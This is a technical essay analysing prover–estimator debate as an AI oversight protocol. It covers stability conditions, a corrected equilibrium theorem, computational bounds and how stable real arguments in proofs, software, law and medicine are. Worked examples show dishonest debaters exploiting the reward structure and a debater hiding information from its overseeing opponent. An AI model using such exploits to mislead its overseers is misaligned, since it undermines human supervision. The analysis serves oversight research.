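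Wider conjunctions make the payoff smaller still. For 1,024 steps, repeated halving gives a ρᵈ⁺¹ of 2,048, two levels of 32-way splits give 32,768, and a single split into all 1,024 steps gives more than a million. To do better, Alice needs an argument with a different structure, in which the conclusion can hold even if several subclaims fail.

One delicate split is enough to make an otherwise stable tree unstable, because the protocol uses the same reward ratio at every split. The tree with 59,049 leaves contains 7,381 splits. Suppose all of them are unanimous majorities except for one conjunction just above the leaves, and the designer sets ρ to 1.8. If Bob is honest, Alice earns 0.029. But Bob can also deny the main claim and make his errors slightly larger along the path to the conjunction, so that Alice follows it. Each of the four majorities on the way divides his error by about 1.8,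 and the conjunction then divides it by 9. His error on the final subclaim is about 0.011, and Alice earns that amount. This is less than she earns when Bob is honest, so Bob gains by lying.

To prevent this, the designer has to set ρ to 9 for the whole debate, which reduces Alice's guaranteed payoff to 0.0000019. The telescoping sum in the proof would also cancel if the rewards at each level grew by that level's own ρ. One level of conjunctions would then contribute only one factor of 9, and the guaranteed payoff would shrink by a factor of about 170 (9 × 1.8⁵) instead of 531,441. But the designer would have to know in advance which level contained the conjunctions.

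Fractional block sensitivity can also be understood through spot checks, in which someone with a list of claimed answers looks up the real answers at a few random positions. Kulkarni and Tal note that, up to a constant factor, fractional block sensitivity equals the average number of positions the checker must examine to have at least an even chance of catching any error that changes the result. In the tree of unanimous majorities, the main claim can be false only if at least 3,125 of the 59,049 leaves are false, since five out of nine must fail at each of five levels. If it is false, examining 13 random leaves gives a better than even chance of finding a false one. In the tree of conjunctions, one false leaf is enough to make the main claim false, and finding it with the same probability requires examining about 30,000 leaves.

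### The error in the first version

The June 2025 version defined stability differently. If Bob's error on each subclaim was less than ε, the error in the result had to be less than ρε, where ρ is below 1, so errors had to shrink at every level. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example, if Bob believes each subclaim with 90 per cent probability, he should believe the main claim with, say, 95 per cent.

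No rule whose result can change has this property if the errors may be correlated, because all the subclaims can be wrong at once. The 2025 version avoided this problem by restricting the conditional probability that a subclaim is true given the answers to earlier subclaims. In the majority of nine, even if the first four subclaims were wrong, the fifth still had to be right with probability above 90 per cent. This made a run of errors very unlikely, and the majority was wrong less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The same definition supported a theorem on building stable arguments from independent evidence.

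In the discussion under the 2025 post, Barnes called the definition "pretty strong". She pointed out that it excluded every argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a conjunction or a proof that needs all its steps to be correct.

The main theorem was also wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras for the corrected version, found and fixed the error. According to a footnote in the July 2026 paper, the error came from using conditional probabilities in the definition.

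Conditional probabilities can hurt an honest Bob, as in the obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, one of them false. Under the 2025 rules, the software drew the answers in order. When Alice picked a subclaim, Bob had to defend the probability he had assigned to it given the earlier answers.

Suppose Alice always picks the tenth subclaim. Nine times out of ten, the software has already made one of the first nine false, so Bob's probability for the tenth is 100 per cent. Otherwise the first nine have all come out true, and his probability is 0. But the draw is independent of the real answer, and in both cases the tenth subclaim is true in 90 per cent of such questions. Alice earns 0.1 on average by saying "too high" when Bob is at 100 per cent, and 0.9 on average by saying "too low" when he is at 0. She therefore averages 0.18 per debate from a false argument whose flaw she can't find.

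Bob could not stop Alice from collecting a reward. If he treated the ten subclaims as independent, his probability for each would stay at 90 per cent whatever the software drew. But he would then imply a 35 per cent chance that all ten are true (0.9¹⁰). That contradicts the 0 per cent he gave the main claim, so Alice would collect a consistency reward. If he instead gave the main claim 35 per cent from the start, she would collect part of the initial reward for a false answer.

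Under the corrected rules, Bob defends the overall probability of the chosen subclaim, which is 90 per cent whatever the software draws, and Alice's average gain is zero. But an honest Alice can no longer rely on Bob's errors being nearly independent, so her argument has to hold even when they are correlated.

| | June 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Error that the definition limits | Each subclaim's error, given any answers to earlier subclaims | Each subclaim's overall error rate |
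| Probability that Bob must defend | His estimate given the earlier draws | His overall estimate |
| Value of ρ | Below 1, so errors shrink | Normally 1 or more, so errors may grow |
| Size of the errors covered | Below a chosen ε | Any |
| Growth of the rewards per level | 4/(ε(1 − ρ)) | ρ |
| Honest Alice's guaranteed payoff | (1 − ε) × (ε(1 − ρ)/4)ᵈ⁺¹ | 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ |
| Share of correct answers at equilibrium | Above 1 − 4ε | Above 1 − 5ε |

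The correction loosens the condition in one way. A conjunction failed the 2025 definition outright, but it now has a ρ like any other rule, and the designer can decide whether the payoff is worth having.

The rewards also grow more slowly. With ε at 10 per cent and ρ at one half, the 2025 rewards had to increase 80-fold at each level. In a tree with five levels, an honest Alice would have been guaranteed a payoff of about one part in 290 billion, even if her argument was very stable. The 2025 paper therefore relied on shallow trees with very wide splits.

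### How it differs from K-Lipschitz stability

Doubly-efficient debate uses a stability condition called K-Lipschitz, which limits how far the final probability moves when the oracle's probabilities shift. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model each answer from an uncertain oracle as an independent random variable, so its errors can't be coordinated. The table compares this condition with ρ-stability for the same nine subclaims, each wrong 1 per cent of the time.

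| Combining rule and correct answers | Result wrong, independent errors | Result wrong, worst correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, 9 true | 8.6% | 9% |
| All must be true, 8 true | 0.9% | 1% |
| Majority, 9 true | 1 time in 82 million | 1.8% |
| Majority, 6 true | 0.14% | 3% |
| Majority, 5 true | 4.7% | 5% |

Correlation between errors matters little when a single error can overturn the result, but it matters a great deal for the unanimous majority, which is protected only if errors rarely coincide. The K-Lipschitz condition must also hold for large errors, so the unanimous majority still has a K of about 1.3, compared with a ρ of 1.8. For the true conjunction, K and ρ are both 9.

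Each assumption suits its protocol. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge settles a challenge by asking many randomly chosen people, whose chance disagreements are roughly independent. In prover–estimator debate, the probabilities come from Bob, who is trying to win and can correlate his errors however he likes.

K describes a whole program, while ρ describes a single split and compounds with depth. For the conjunction that checks a T-step transcript, K is about T, and halving the transcript gives a ρ of 2 at each split. Over log₂ T levels, those factors multiply to T, which is about the same as K.

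## How much must the debaters know and compute?

A stable argument is useful in prover–estimator debate only if Alice knows the answer to every subclaim that might come up and Bob can give probabilities that she can't reliably beat.

### What Alice has to know

Brown-Cohen and colleagues state the first demand as A-provability, where A is the set of strategies available to Alice, such as all neural networks of a certain size. A decomposition is A-provable with probability 1 − γ if one of those strategies does all of the following on at least that share of questions:

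- It answers the original question correctly.
- It answers every subclaim in the decomposition correctly.
- Given only the question and a position in the underlying proof, it supplies what the proof contains there.

In a tree with nine subclaims per split and five levels, Alice answers only 45 subclaims per debate, nine at each level. But Bob's errors decide which branch she follows, so she has to be ready to answer any of the 66,429 subclaims in the tree. If she had a 99.99 per cent chance of getting each one right, and her errors were independent, she would get them all right for about one question in 770. For majorities of six to three, under the equilibrium theorem she can fail on only one question in 73,000, which would require an error rate of about one in 4.8 billion per subclaim. Real errors tend to cluster on hard questions, so the true requirement is probably less extreme.

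The requirement on the proof stops Alice from inventing evidence to suit the debate. Suppose her proof is a record of 500 safety tests. A fresh copy of her, which knows nothing about the debate, must be able to state what test 212 found, and its account must fit what any other copy would write about the other tests. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even if Alice could write many equally good proofs, she has to settle on one. The proof can have up to qᵈ parts. She never writes it all out, but she must be able to produce any part on request.

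Whether Alice meets the condition depends on how she splits the claim. Suppose she truthfully says that RSA-2048 is not prime. If her subclaims are about which interval contains a factor, she can't answer them, even though she is certain of the conclusion. She can answer subclaims about the steps of her primality test, but the test is a chain of about 2,000 squarings that must all be right. Halving the chain repeatedly gives 11 levels with ρ = 2, so her guaranteed payoff is about 1/4,096.

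Some knowledge may have no suitable decomposition. In the discussion under the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes gives the example of unsupervised translation. A model trained on a lot of text in two languages, but on no translations between them, might translate a sentence correctly because its translation fits all of that text. Yet it may be unable to give a small set of facts that shows the translation is correct. Barnes adds that such cases may be relatively rare.

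Irving explained in the same discussion why the theory needs A-provability. Mathematicians can use polynomials to rewrite a problem so that the evidence for its answer is spread over a very large number of values. That would make almost any argument stable, but Alice generally couldn't calculate the values, because each can depend on exponentially many cases.

### How large Bob has to be

The soundness theorem says that a good enough Bob exists among circuits of size

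O(q · 2<sup>3q</sup> · n · d² / η²),

where n is the length of the question, η is the extra payoff that a dishonest Alice may gain, and the O means that the formula ignores constant factors. Each gate of the circuit may also run Alice.

The formula comes from counting the corrections in the proof's online gradient descent, which starts with equal probabilities for all 2<sup>q</sup> combinations of true and false. Each correction responds to a test whose average result differs by at least δ between Bob's probabilities and the truth. A correction of the right size reduces the average squared distance between his probabilities and the truth by at least δ²/2<sup>q</sup>. That distance starts below 1 and can't become negative, so there can be at most 2<sup>q</sup>/δ² corrections, however hard the subclaims are. For three subclaims and δ = 0.01, the limit is 80,000.

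| Factor | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 2<sup>q</sup>/δ² | The number of corrections |
| A second 2<sup>q</sup> | Each correction changes the probability of every combination |
| A third 2<sup>q</sup> | An allowance for writing out the whole distribution |
| q · n | One test can run Alice q times and has to read all the subclaims |
| d²/η² | Alice's small gains add up over the rounds, so δ has to be η/(2d + 1) |

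Two changes would together reduce 2<sup>3q</sup> to roughly 2<sup>q</sup>, apart from a further factor of q. The first is to drop the third 2<sup>q</sup>, which looks unnecessary because the corrections already produce every probability in the distribution. The second is to replace gradient descent with multiplicative weights, which rescales probabilities instead of adding to them. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compares the two methods and shows that multiplicative weights needs a number of corrections proportional to q, while gradient descent needs a number proportional to 2<sup>q</sup>.

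The same paper shows that this approach can't do much better, because a predictor that only runs the tests, without looking inside them, must run them at least on the order of 2<sup>q</sup>/δ² times. The limit doesn't apply if Bob works another way, for example if he already knows the answers.

Several results also suggest that Bob must be larger than the tests he withstands. In *Supersimulators*, Dwork and Tankala (2025) found an exception. A predictor can withstand tests far larger than itself when the permitted size of the tests depends on the problem. This offers little practical help, because the predictor in their example could have any size from n to n raised to a 301-digit power. According to *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025), which replaced that paper, the exception was already implicit in the strictest version of the medical board's audit,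 where the board can read the program's code.

The exponential factor limits how many subclaims Alice can use in her argument. Nine subclaims have 512 combinations, but a debate about 60 drug trials would require Bob to assign about 10¹⁸ probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat q as a small, fixed number.

### When Bob costs less than the full argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's computation as "comparable" to Alice's. They also claim a polynomial improvement over checking the full argument when q is fixed and ρ is much smaller than q. Both claims are about how computation grows as questions get longer, so 2<sup>3q</sup> counts as a constant. The choice of η also matters.

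The equilibrium theorem sets η to ε/ρᵈ⁺¹. Substituting this into the formula gives

q · 2<sup>3q</sup> · n · d² · ρ<sup>2(d+1)</sup> / ε².

Doubly-efficient debate would require Alice to write out all qᵈ leaves. Each extra level multiplies her work by q and Bob's bound by about ρ², so his bound can fall below her work only if ρ² is less than q. If ρ is 4, q must exceed 16. At q = 17, 2<sup>3q</sup> is already 2⁵¹, or about two quadrillion, and each extra level offsets that by a factor of only 17/16.

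The next table shows how large a tree must be before 2<sup>3q</sup> · ρ<sup>2(d+1)</sup> is smaller than qᵈ. It leaves out the remaining factors, which would make the trees even larger. The last column replaces 2<sup>3q</sup> with 2<sup>q</sup>.

| Every split is | q | ρ² | Levels needed | Leaves in that tree | Leaves with 2<sup>q</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A unanimous majority of 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 25 | 850 billion | 180,000 |
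| A unanimous majority of 9 | 9 | 3.24 | 20 | 10¹⁹ | 43 million |
| A majority of 6 to 3 | 9 | 9 | No depth is enough | – | – |
| A majority of 40 to 20 | 60 | 16 | 97 | 10¹⁷² | 10⁶⁰ |
| A conjunction of 9, all true | 9 | 81 | No depth is enough | – | – |

These figures follow from upper bounds. Nobody has measured how much computation a real Bob would need, and it could be far less. But the figures show how much the claimed improvement depends on its conditions. For unanimous majorities of nine, the tree grows ninefold per level and Bob's bound only about threefold, so the bound eventually falls below the size of the tree. For majorities of six to three, the proof gives no saving at any depth, even though ρ is only a third of q. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how small Bob's circuit could be when ρ is held constant.

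### Could training find such a Bob?

The correction procedure can't serve as a training method, because computing the true answers it needs would take exponential time. Once built, Bob needs only a list of which tests to run and how far to move his probabilities after each. Whether ordinary training would produce anything equivalent is an open question.

The nearest theoretical result is in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, by Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023). A multicalibrated predictor is right on average within every group of cases that a given set of tests can pick out, even when the tests use its predictions as input. For yes-or-no outcomes, this is essentially what Bob needs. They prove that, for all but a limited number of values of n, the network of size n with the lowest squared error is multicalibrated against tests of size k. If a test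 still detects an error of √α, attaching that test to the network gives a slightly larger network whose squared error is lower by α. The squared error lies between 0 and 1, so improvements that large can happen at no more than (k + 2)/α sizes.

For an error of 0.1, there are about 100 times k unlucky sizes, so a network a few thousand times larger than the tests is unlikely to have an unlucky size. Debate needs a much smaller error. With majorities of six to three, five levels and ε at 1 per cent, δ is about 1.2 millionths. The number of unlucky sizes could then be 640 billion times k, and the theorem guarantees nothing about a Bob smaller than that.

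Błasiok and colleagues also warn that their result is about what networks can represent. It doesn't show that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, finds the best network, or how many examples it would need. It assumes a fixed set of questions with known answers, whereas in a debate a person judges only the last subclaim. At every higher level, the rewards compare Bob's probability with his own probabilities one level down, so an error near the leaves can mislead him about everything above. The mix of subclaims he faces also changes whenever Alice changes her strategy.

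The researcher Jacob Pfau raised a similar doubt in the discussion of the 2025 post, asking Barnes whether she thought the existence of small circuits for Bob was too weak a result to matter in practice. She replied that her main concern had always been the honest arguments that the protocol rejects.

### How many debates training needs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a useful training signal takes about ρᵈ debates, which is 64 when ρ is 4 and there are three levels. The number can be much higher if payoffs vary a lot from debate to debate. Suppose a dishonest Alice always ends up with a subclaim to which Bob assigns a probability of 90 per cent. If she says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 otherwise. Her average payoff is zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3, but training has to detect a gap of about 1/256 between honest and dishonest payoffs. It takes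 about 5,900 debates for the standard error of her average to fall to the size of that gap.

The October 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues doesn't need an elaborate Bob. Alice states her answer to every subclaim, and Bob calculates ρ for her split without estimating whether any subclaim is true. If ρ is above the agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities based on how much the conclusion depends on each one. For example, if Alice says that six of nine studies support a false claim, at least two of those six must be false. Bob picks one of the six at random and has at least a one-in-three chance of choosing a false one, which corresponds to a ρ of 3.

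Over d levels, Bob exposes a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, about 290 debates on the same question are enough to expose it with 99 per cent probability. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box and every leaf contains a different question. A judge needs at least 63 human answers to be right 99 per cent of the time about an argument with the same ρ and depth, even with an honest Bob helping. Under the new protocol, Alice must still be able to solve every subclaim in her tree.

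In prover–estimator debate, training must also keep Bob up to date with Alice. If Bob gets ten updates for each of Alice's, and every update takes the same amount of compute, his updates use ten-elevenths of the training compute.

An example by Lechner and colleagues shows that a debater can keep giving a wrong answer when her opponent has no reason to improve. The debaters face the same yes-or-no question repeatedly. Alice picks an answer and one of two pieces of evidence. One piece leads to the correct verdict whatever Bob replies, while the other leaves the verdict dependent on his reply. Neither debater knows which piece is which, so Alice starts with a random choice and changes it only when she loses. One time in four, she starts with the wrong answer and the inconclusive evidence. If Bob's reply happens to support her, she wins every round and never finds out that she is wrong. Over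 1,000 rounds, she gives at least 250 wrong answers on average.

If Bob is trained to minimise the number of rounds he could lose in the worst case, his useless replies count as optimal, because he loses every round against a perfect Alice whatever strategy he uses. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses he could have avoided. Bob then always argues against Alice's answer, and she makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. This objective isn't always enough. In another of their examples, opposing debaters can be wrong half the time, while cooperating ones make at most one mistake. Both examples are artificial and use simple verdicts without probabilities, so they don't show how often prover–estimator training would fail.

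The number of possible arguments is a further difficulty. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies players who can always look up the best reply to an opponent's past moves. Even with this ability, a player whose moves are 300-bit messages may need around 10⁴⁵ rounds to do nearly as well as the best fixed strategy. Adding random noise to the payoffs before looking up the best reply reduces this to tens of thousands. *The Hidden Game Problem* (2025) shows that learning can also be fast when a small, unknown set of moves beats all the others, as good arguments might beat irrelevant ones, but it leaves a version for large language models to future work. Both results assume that a player can find a best reply, which is the hard part when the reply is a set of probabilities for an obfuscated argument.

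### When Alice knows more than Bob

The soundness theorem gives Bob an unusual advantage by letting his circuit run Alice. If she secretly knows which of her ten subclaims is false, he can run her to find out which one she would choose and lower its probability in advance. Bob also becomes more capable as Alice does, because the theorem measures his circuit's size by how often it runs her.

In real training, Bob has this advantage only if the developer provides it. Irving answered the question about hidden flaws by saying that both debaters share the same heuristics. The commenter objected that this assumption didn't seem to be stated anywhere, and Irving agreed that the paper had failed to make it explicit. He wrote that any result of this kind needs "some kind of 'B knows what A knows' invariant", which fails if Alice is a stronger or very different model.

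Starting both debaters from the same model satisfies the condition only at first. Training then rewards Alice for finding errors that Bob misses, so their knowledge may diverge. Irving suggests giving Bob access to Alice's context, which would have to include, for example, the results of any private tests she has run on a program. Her written reasoning helps Bob only to the extent that it contains what she knows, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave for future work the problem that debaters may hide information in the subclaims. A developer who used an older model as Bob to supervise a newer Alice would break the condition from the start.

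## Which real arguments are stable?

An argument is stable if its conclusion survives when some of its parts turn out to be wrong. In their post on prover–estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. The logical shape of an argument gives a first estimate, because two rules follow from the way ρ is calculated:

- If at least m of n subclaims must fail to overturn the conclusion, ρ is at most n/m. It equals n/m when the subclaims are interchangeable.
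- If there are k separate ways to overturn the conclusion, with no subclaim in common, ρ is at least k.

| Claim, where the claim is true | Shape | ρ for a single split |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 steps of a proof are correct | Conjunction | 100 |
| All 100 clauses of a contract are sound | Conjunction | 100 |
| At least 15 of 20 tests support a program, and all 20 do | Threshold | 3.3 |
| Most of 60 drug trials are favourable, and 40 are | Majority | 4 |
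| A trial with 200 patients has a statistically significant result | Threshold, narrowly passed | About 100 |
| Most of 6,561 weak clues favour a translation, and 52 per cent do | Majority, narrowly won | 26 |

### Mathematical proofs

Mathematicians often find mistakes in published proofs but usually still accept the theorem, even though, strictly, a proof fails if any of its steps fails.

The best recent evidence comes from *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026). They translated the statements of the main results from 50 papers, published in this leading journal since 2020, into the proof-checking language Lean. They reviewed the statements, then had AI models search for errors. Seven of the 50 theorems were false as printed because the paper had left out an assumption. One of them bounds a probability by an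 expression containing the logarithm of a number ℓ. If ℓ is 1, the logarithm is zero but the probability isn't, so the theorem needs the assumption that ℓ is at least 2.

Browning and colleagues call essentially all of these slips trivial. By October 2, 2026, AI systems had produced machine-checked proofs of 40 of the 50 statements, with any missing assumptions restored. The sample favours theorems that are easy to state in Lean and excludes retractions, so it can't show how often a published proof fails completely.

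Larger surveys find errors at similar rates. *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) reports an automated scan of more than 65,000 mathematics papers, which found errors in 6.1 per cent of those on category theory and 11.4 per cent of those on dynamical systems. These rates don't show how many of the theorems are false, because some errors disappear as soon as someone works through the details. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes an AI system that translates the literature on finite simple groups into Lean and typically detects and corrects one class of errors while constructing the proofs.

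The pattern is similar in AI research, where many papers combine mathematics with experiments. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts checked 316 possible mistakes that a language model had flagged in 60 published papers and confirmed 263 of them. That is more than four per paper, but most mistakes the model detects are minor and don't change the main conclusions. If a paper's conclusions depended on every statement in it, four mistakes would almost always invalidate them.

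The main theorem of prover–estimator debate is another repaired result, since honesty is still the best strategy under the corrected rules.

Being repairable does not make a proof more stable in a debate. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, each with a backup, so that the proof fails only if some step and its backup are both wrong. Bob can say this has happened at one step, but that he doesn't know which. He then gives each of the 200 subclaims a 99 per cent chance of being true while denying the conclusion. There are still 100 separate ways to overturn the proof, so ρ is still 100.

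The same applies to two proofs of 100 steps each. Bob says each proof contains one error, and again he is wrong by only 1 per cent on each step. A mathematician would find the second proof very reassuring, because two unrelated proofs are unlikely to both be wrong. The corrected definition of ρ does not account for this, since it allows errors to coincide. Machine checking avoids the problem by removing doubt about the individual steps.

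### Software

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate debate with an AI system that writes large pull requests. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which another programmer normally reviews before they take effect. In the example, one debater writes the code and the other reviews it:

1. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The coder traces the function step by step on that input.
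3. The reviewer disputes one step, where the function calls a library (ready-made code from elsewhere).
4. The coder cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of the library from the one in the documentation.

The judge now only has to look up which version is running. This works well because the reviewer knows where the flaw is. In their post, Brown-Cohen and Irving describe a harder case: a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function probably has many bugs, but even the programmer who wrote it may not know where they are.

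Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that in prover–estimator debate, Alice would have to defend her code with reliable test coverage. The stability of her argument depends on how many tests can mislead before the conclusion fails. The next table assumes that all 20 of her tests really support the code and that the debate has one split.

| Tests that must support the code | Failures that overturn the conclusion | ρ | Honest Alice's guaranteed payoff |
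|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.0025 |
| At least 18 | 3 | 6.7 | 0.023 |
| At least 15 | 6 | 3.3 | 0.09 |
| At least 11 | 10 | 2 | 0.25 |

The lower rows apply only if the tests overlap. If 20 tests examine the same feature in different ways, Alice's argument can still hold if she loses a few. If each test covers a different feature, losing one means that a feature may be broken, so the first row applies.

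Most programs have to do several things, so their tests overlap only in part. Suppose a change has six features and Alice supplies three tests for each, with the majority deciding whether the feature works. Bob can deny her conclusion by doubting any two tests of the same feature. Each majority has a ρ of 1.5, and all six features must work, so the total ρ is 6 × 1.5 = 9. With one conclusive test per feature, ρ would be 6. The extra tests would make the code safer if they rarely misled at the same time, but ρ also covers cases where they mislead together.

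In the library example, the tests can easily all give misleading results for the same reason. If the programmer runs all 20 tests on a computer with the old version of the library, they will all pass, and the live system will still fail. Dependent evidence like this is a general problem for attempts to make arguments stable.

The standard the software must meet matters as much as the tests. A claim that a program handles at least 90 per cent of ordinary requests correctly has a ρ of about 10 if the program handles all of them correctly. For 99.9 per cent, ρ is about 1,000. A claim that no attacker can break in allows no exceptions, so one faulty line can make it false even if every other line is perfect. In 2014, Apple had to issue an urgent update because one duplicated line of code made its devices skip part of the check that a website was genuine.

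Debate can therefore reward an honest programmer much more easily for showing that software is useful than for showing that it is secure. But if the code has a hole and Alice knows where it is, she can answer that the code is insecure and point to the hole, an argument with a ρ of 1.

### Laws and contracts

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) mention costly commas, citing press reports. One report concerns the United States tariff act of 1872. Its drafters wanted to exempt "fruit plants, tropical and semi-tropical" from import duty if they were for cultivation. Someone copying the text moved the comma one word to the left, so that it read "fruit, plants tropical and semi-tropical" (Futility Closet, 2025). Importers argued that all tropical fruit was now exempt, and the Treasury eventually had to agree. Futility Closet puts the lost revenue at about $1 million. The figure in the headline of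 the report that the 2023 paper cites is $38.4 million, presumably in modern money.

In a more recent case, a missing comma decided whether delivery drivers for a Maine dairy could claim overtime. State law exempted several activities from overtime, ending with "packing for shipment or distribution" of certain foods. The drivers distributed milk but didn't pack it, so they had a right to overtime unless "distribution" was a separate item in the list. A comma after "shipment" would have settled the question, but Maine's drafting manual discouraged it, as Weaver (2017) notes in *First Circuit Cites Volume 126 Note on State Legislative Drafting*. The appeals court found the law ambiguous and therefore read it in the drivers' favour, according to the ABA Journal's *Oxford comma issue benefits drivers in overtime case*. Ragan's *Costly commas and other pricey punctuation goofs* puts the cost to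 the dairy at $5 million.

Under the court's rule, the drivers needed only one reasonable reading of the law that favoured them, while the dairy had to exclude every such reading. The dairy's argument was therefore a conjunction of claims, one for each reading it had to exclude.

A Canadian case shows how uncertain an expert's answer about a single clause can be. In 2002 the cable company Rogers signed a contract with a telephone company, now Bell Aliant, to use its utility poles for $9.60 per pole a year. The clause on the contract's length said it would last five years "and thereafter for successive five (5) year terms", and then, after a comma, gave a right to terminate with one year's notice. Bell Aliant gave notice in January 2005, more than two years before the first term ended. Rogers replied that neither side could terminate without cause during that term.

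In 2006 Canada's telecommunications regulator, the CRTC, found the clause "clear and unambiguous" and sided with Bell Aliant, reasoning that the comma extended the right of termination to the first five years. Rogers asked it to reconsider, citing the French version of the standard contract, the history of the negotiations, the rules of punctuation and the general principles for interpreting contracts. Under the French version, notice had to come one year before the contract expired. The CRTC (2007) then reversed its decision, writing that the French wording "can be interpreted in only one way" (quoted in the legal magazine Slaw, *Rogers Wins “Comma” Contract Dispute With Bell Aliant*). According to the trade publication Cartt.ca, the first ruling had cost Rogers about $700,000 in higher fees, compared with initial reports of over $2 million.

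The three cases are famous because they were expensive, so we can't use them to estimate how often a comma matters. But they help separate two questions that debaters might ask about a contract.

The claim that the whole contract is sound is a conjunction of claims about its clauses. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob names the faulty clause and a person is asked about that clause alone. In the Canadian case, the regulator, a body of experts, answered such a question with confidence and changed its mind a year later. A judge who asked in 2006 would have rewarded the side that the regulator later found to be wrong.

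Arguments about the other question, what a particular clause means, can be quite stable. If Rogers's four kinds of evidence all support one reading of the clause, and two would be enough, Bob must make three of them fail, so ρ is 4/3. Lawyers often have several kinds of evidence, such as earlier drafts, other clauses and the purpose of the agreement. A debate about what one clause means therefore has much better prospects than a debate about whether a long document contains any mistake.

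### Empirical science

Scientists have measured how many observations it takes to overturn a published result. They were assessing the reliability of research, not testing debate, so translating their figures into values of ρ is an inference.

In medicine, a common measure called the fragility index counts how many patients in a clinical trial would need to have had a different outcome for a statistically significant result to lose its significance. Suppose one of 100 patients given a drug has a heart attack, compared with nine of 100 given a placebo. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 1.8 per cent of the time (p = 0.018), which is below the usual limit of 5 per cent. If one more patient in the drug group had a heart attack, the figure would rise to 5.8 per cent, so the fragility index is 1.

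A different outcome for any one of the 99 patients in the drug group who stayed well could change the result, so Bob has at least 99 separate ways to overturn it, and ρ is at least 99. He can deny that the result is significant while being wrong by only about 1 per cent on each patient.

A higher fragility index doesn't always mean a lower ρ, because ρ depends on the share of patients whose outcomes must change, not the number. In a trial with 4,000 patients per group, 200 heart attacks in the drug group against 250 in the other give a similar p-value, and nine patients' outcomes must change before the result loses its significance. But Bob can now spread his doubt across the 3,800 patients in the drug group who stayed well, so ρ is at least 3,800/9, or about 422.

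*The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile* (Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues, 2014) calculated the index for 399 trials from leading medical journals. The median trial had 682 patients and the median index was 8. A quarter of the trials had an index of 3 or less. In 53 per cent, the index was smaller than the number of patients the researchers had lost track of, so the missing patients alone could have changed the result. A trial with 682 patients in two equal groups, about 50 events in the drug group and an index of 8 would have a ρ of at least about 36.

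Economists have found similar weaknesses in much larger datasets. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020), Broderick, Giordano and Meager ask how little data someone would have to remove to reverse a study's conclusion. There are too many subsets to try them all, so their method estimates how much each observation affects the result and removes the ones that affect it most. They found that removing less than 1 per cent of the sample could overturn the results of several influential papers, though other results held up.

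Their most extreme example is a study of small loans in Mexico that covered 16,560 households. The original estimate was that access to loans slightly reduced the profits of household businesses, although the effect was not statistically significant. Removing a single household made the estimated effect positive, and removing 15 made it statistically significant as well.

This may not be the worst case for debate. If only one of the 16,560 households can reverse the estimate by itself, Bob can't spread his doubt evenly over all of them. To deny the result on that basis, he has to claim that this household's record is wrong, and Alice will take the debate straight to that record. ρ is high only when many different small groups of observations could each reverse the result. Broderick, Giordano and Meager look for the single most influential group, so their figures give only an upper limit on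 ρ.

The leave-one-out check in a meta-analysis can also give a different impression from ρ. Suppose a large trial carries 60 per cent of the weight, four small ones carry 10 per cent each, and the conclusion follows the weighted majority. If all five trials are favourable, leaving out the large one removes most of the evidence. But ρ is 1, because the conclusion fails exactly when the large trial does, so errors in the trials are not amplified in the conclusion. A low ρ means that a lie about the conclusion requires an equally large lie about some subclaim, not that there is plenty of evidence.

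How far down the debate goes also matters, because a stable body of evidence can consist of studies that are individually very unstable. For the drug literature in which 40 of 60 trials are favourable, ρ is 4. If people can judge each trial by reading its report, an honest Alice is guaranteed 1/4², or 0.063. But Bob may dispute what happened to individual patients. If the trials resemble the one with 200 patients, the designer then has to set ρ to about 100, and with two levels Alice's guarantee falls to about one millionth.

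Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability a natural requirement for questions that involve uncertain judgement, because an argument that a tiny change can overturn is unreliable anyway. This is a good defence in medicine. If a different outcome for one patient would have reversed a trial's result, doctors shouldn't put much trust in that trial, and we lose little if debate doesn't reward arguments that depend on it. The defence fails for a correct proof, which can be completely reliable even though every step is essential.

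### Knowledge without a short argument

Some knowledge comes from too many examples to reduce to a short list of reasons. An experienced translator may know that a phrase sounds wrong without being able to explain why. Similarly, the language model in Barnes's example of unsupervised translation may be unable to explain its choice of wording, which could depend on thousands of weak patterns.

Evidence of this kind can be stable, since no single pattern decides the answer, but the amount of it is a problem. Suppose 52 per cent of 6,561 equally weak clues favour the right translation. If Alice puts them to a single vote, overturning the result would require 132 of the 3,412 favourable clues to flip, so ρ is about 26. But Bob would have to assign probabilities to 2⁶⁵⁶¹ combinations of answers, which is impossible.

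Alice could instead arrange the clues in a tree with nine subclaims per split and four levels, and take a majority vote at each split. Bob's task is then manageable, but about half the groups at the bottom will divide five to four. These groups have a ρ of 5. The designer must use that value for the whole tree, so her guaranteed payoff falls from about 0.0015 with the single vote to 1/5⁵, or about 0.0003.

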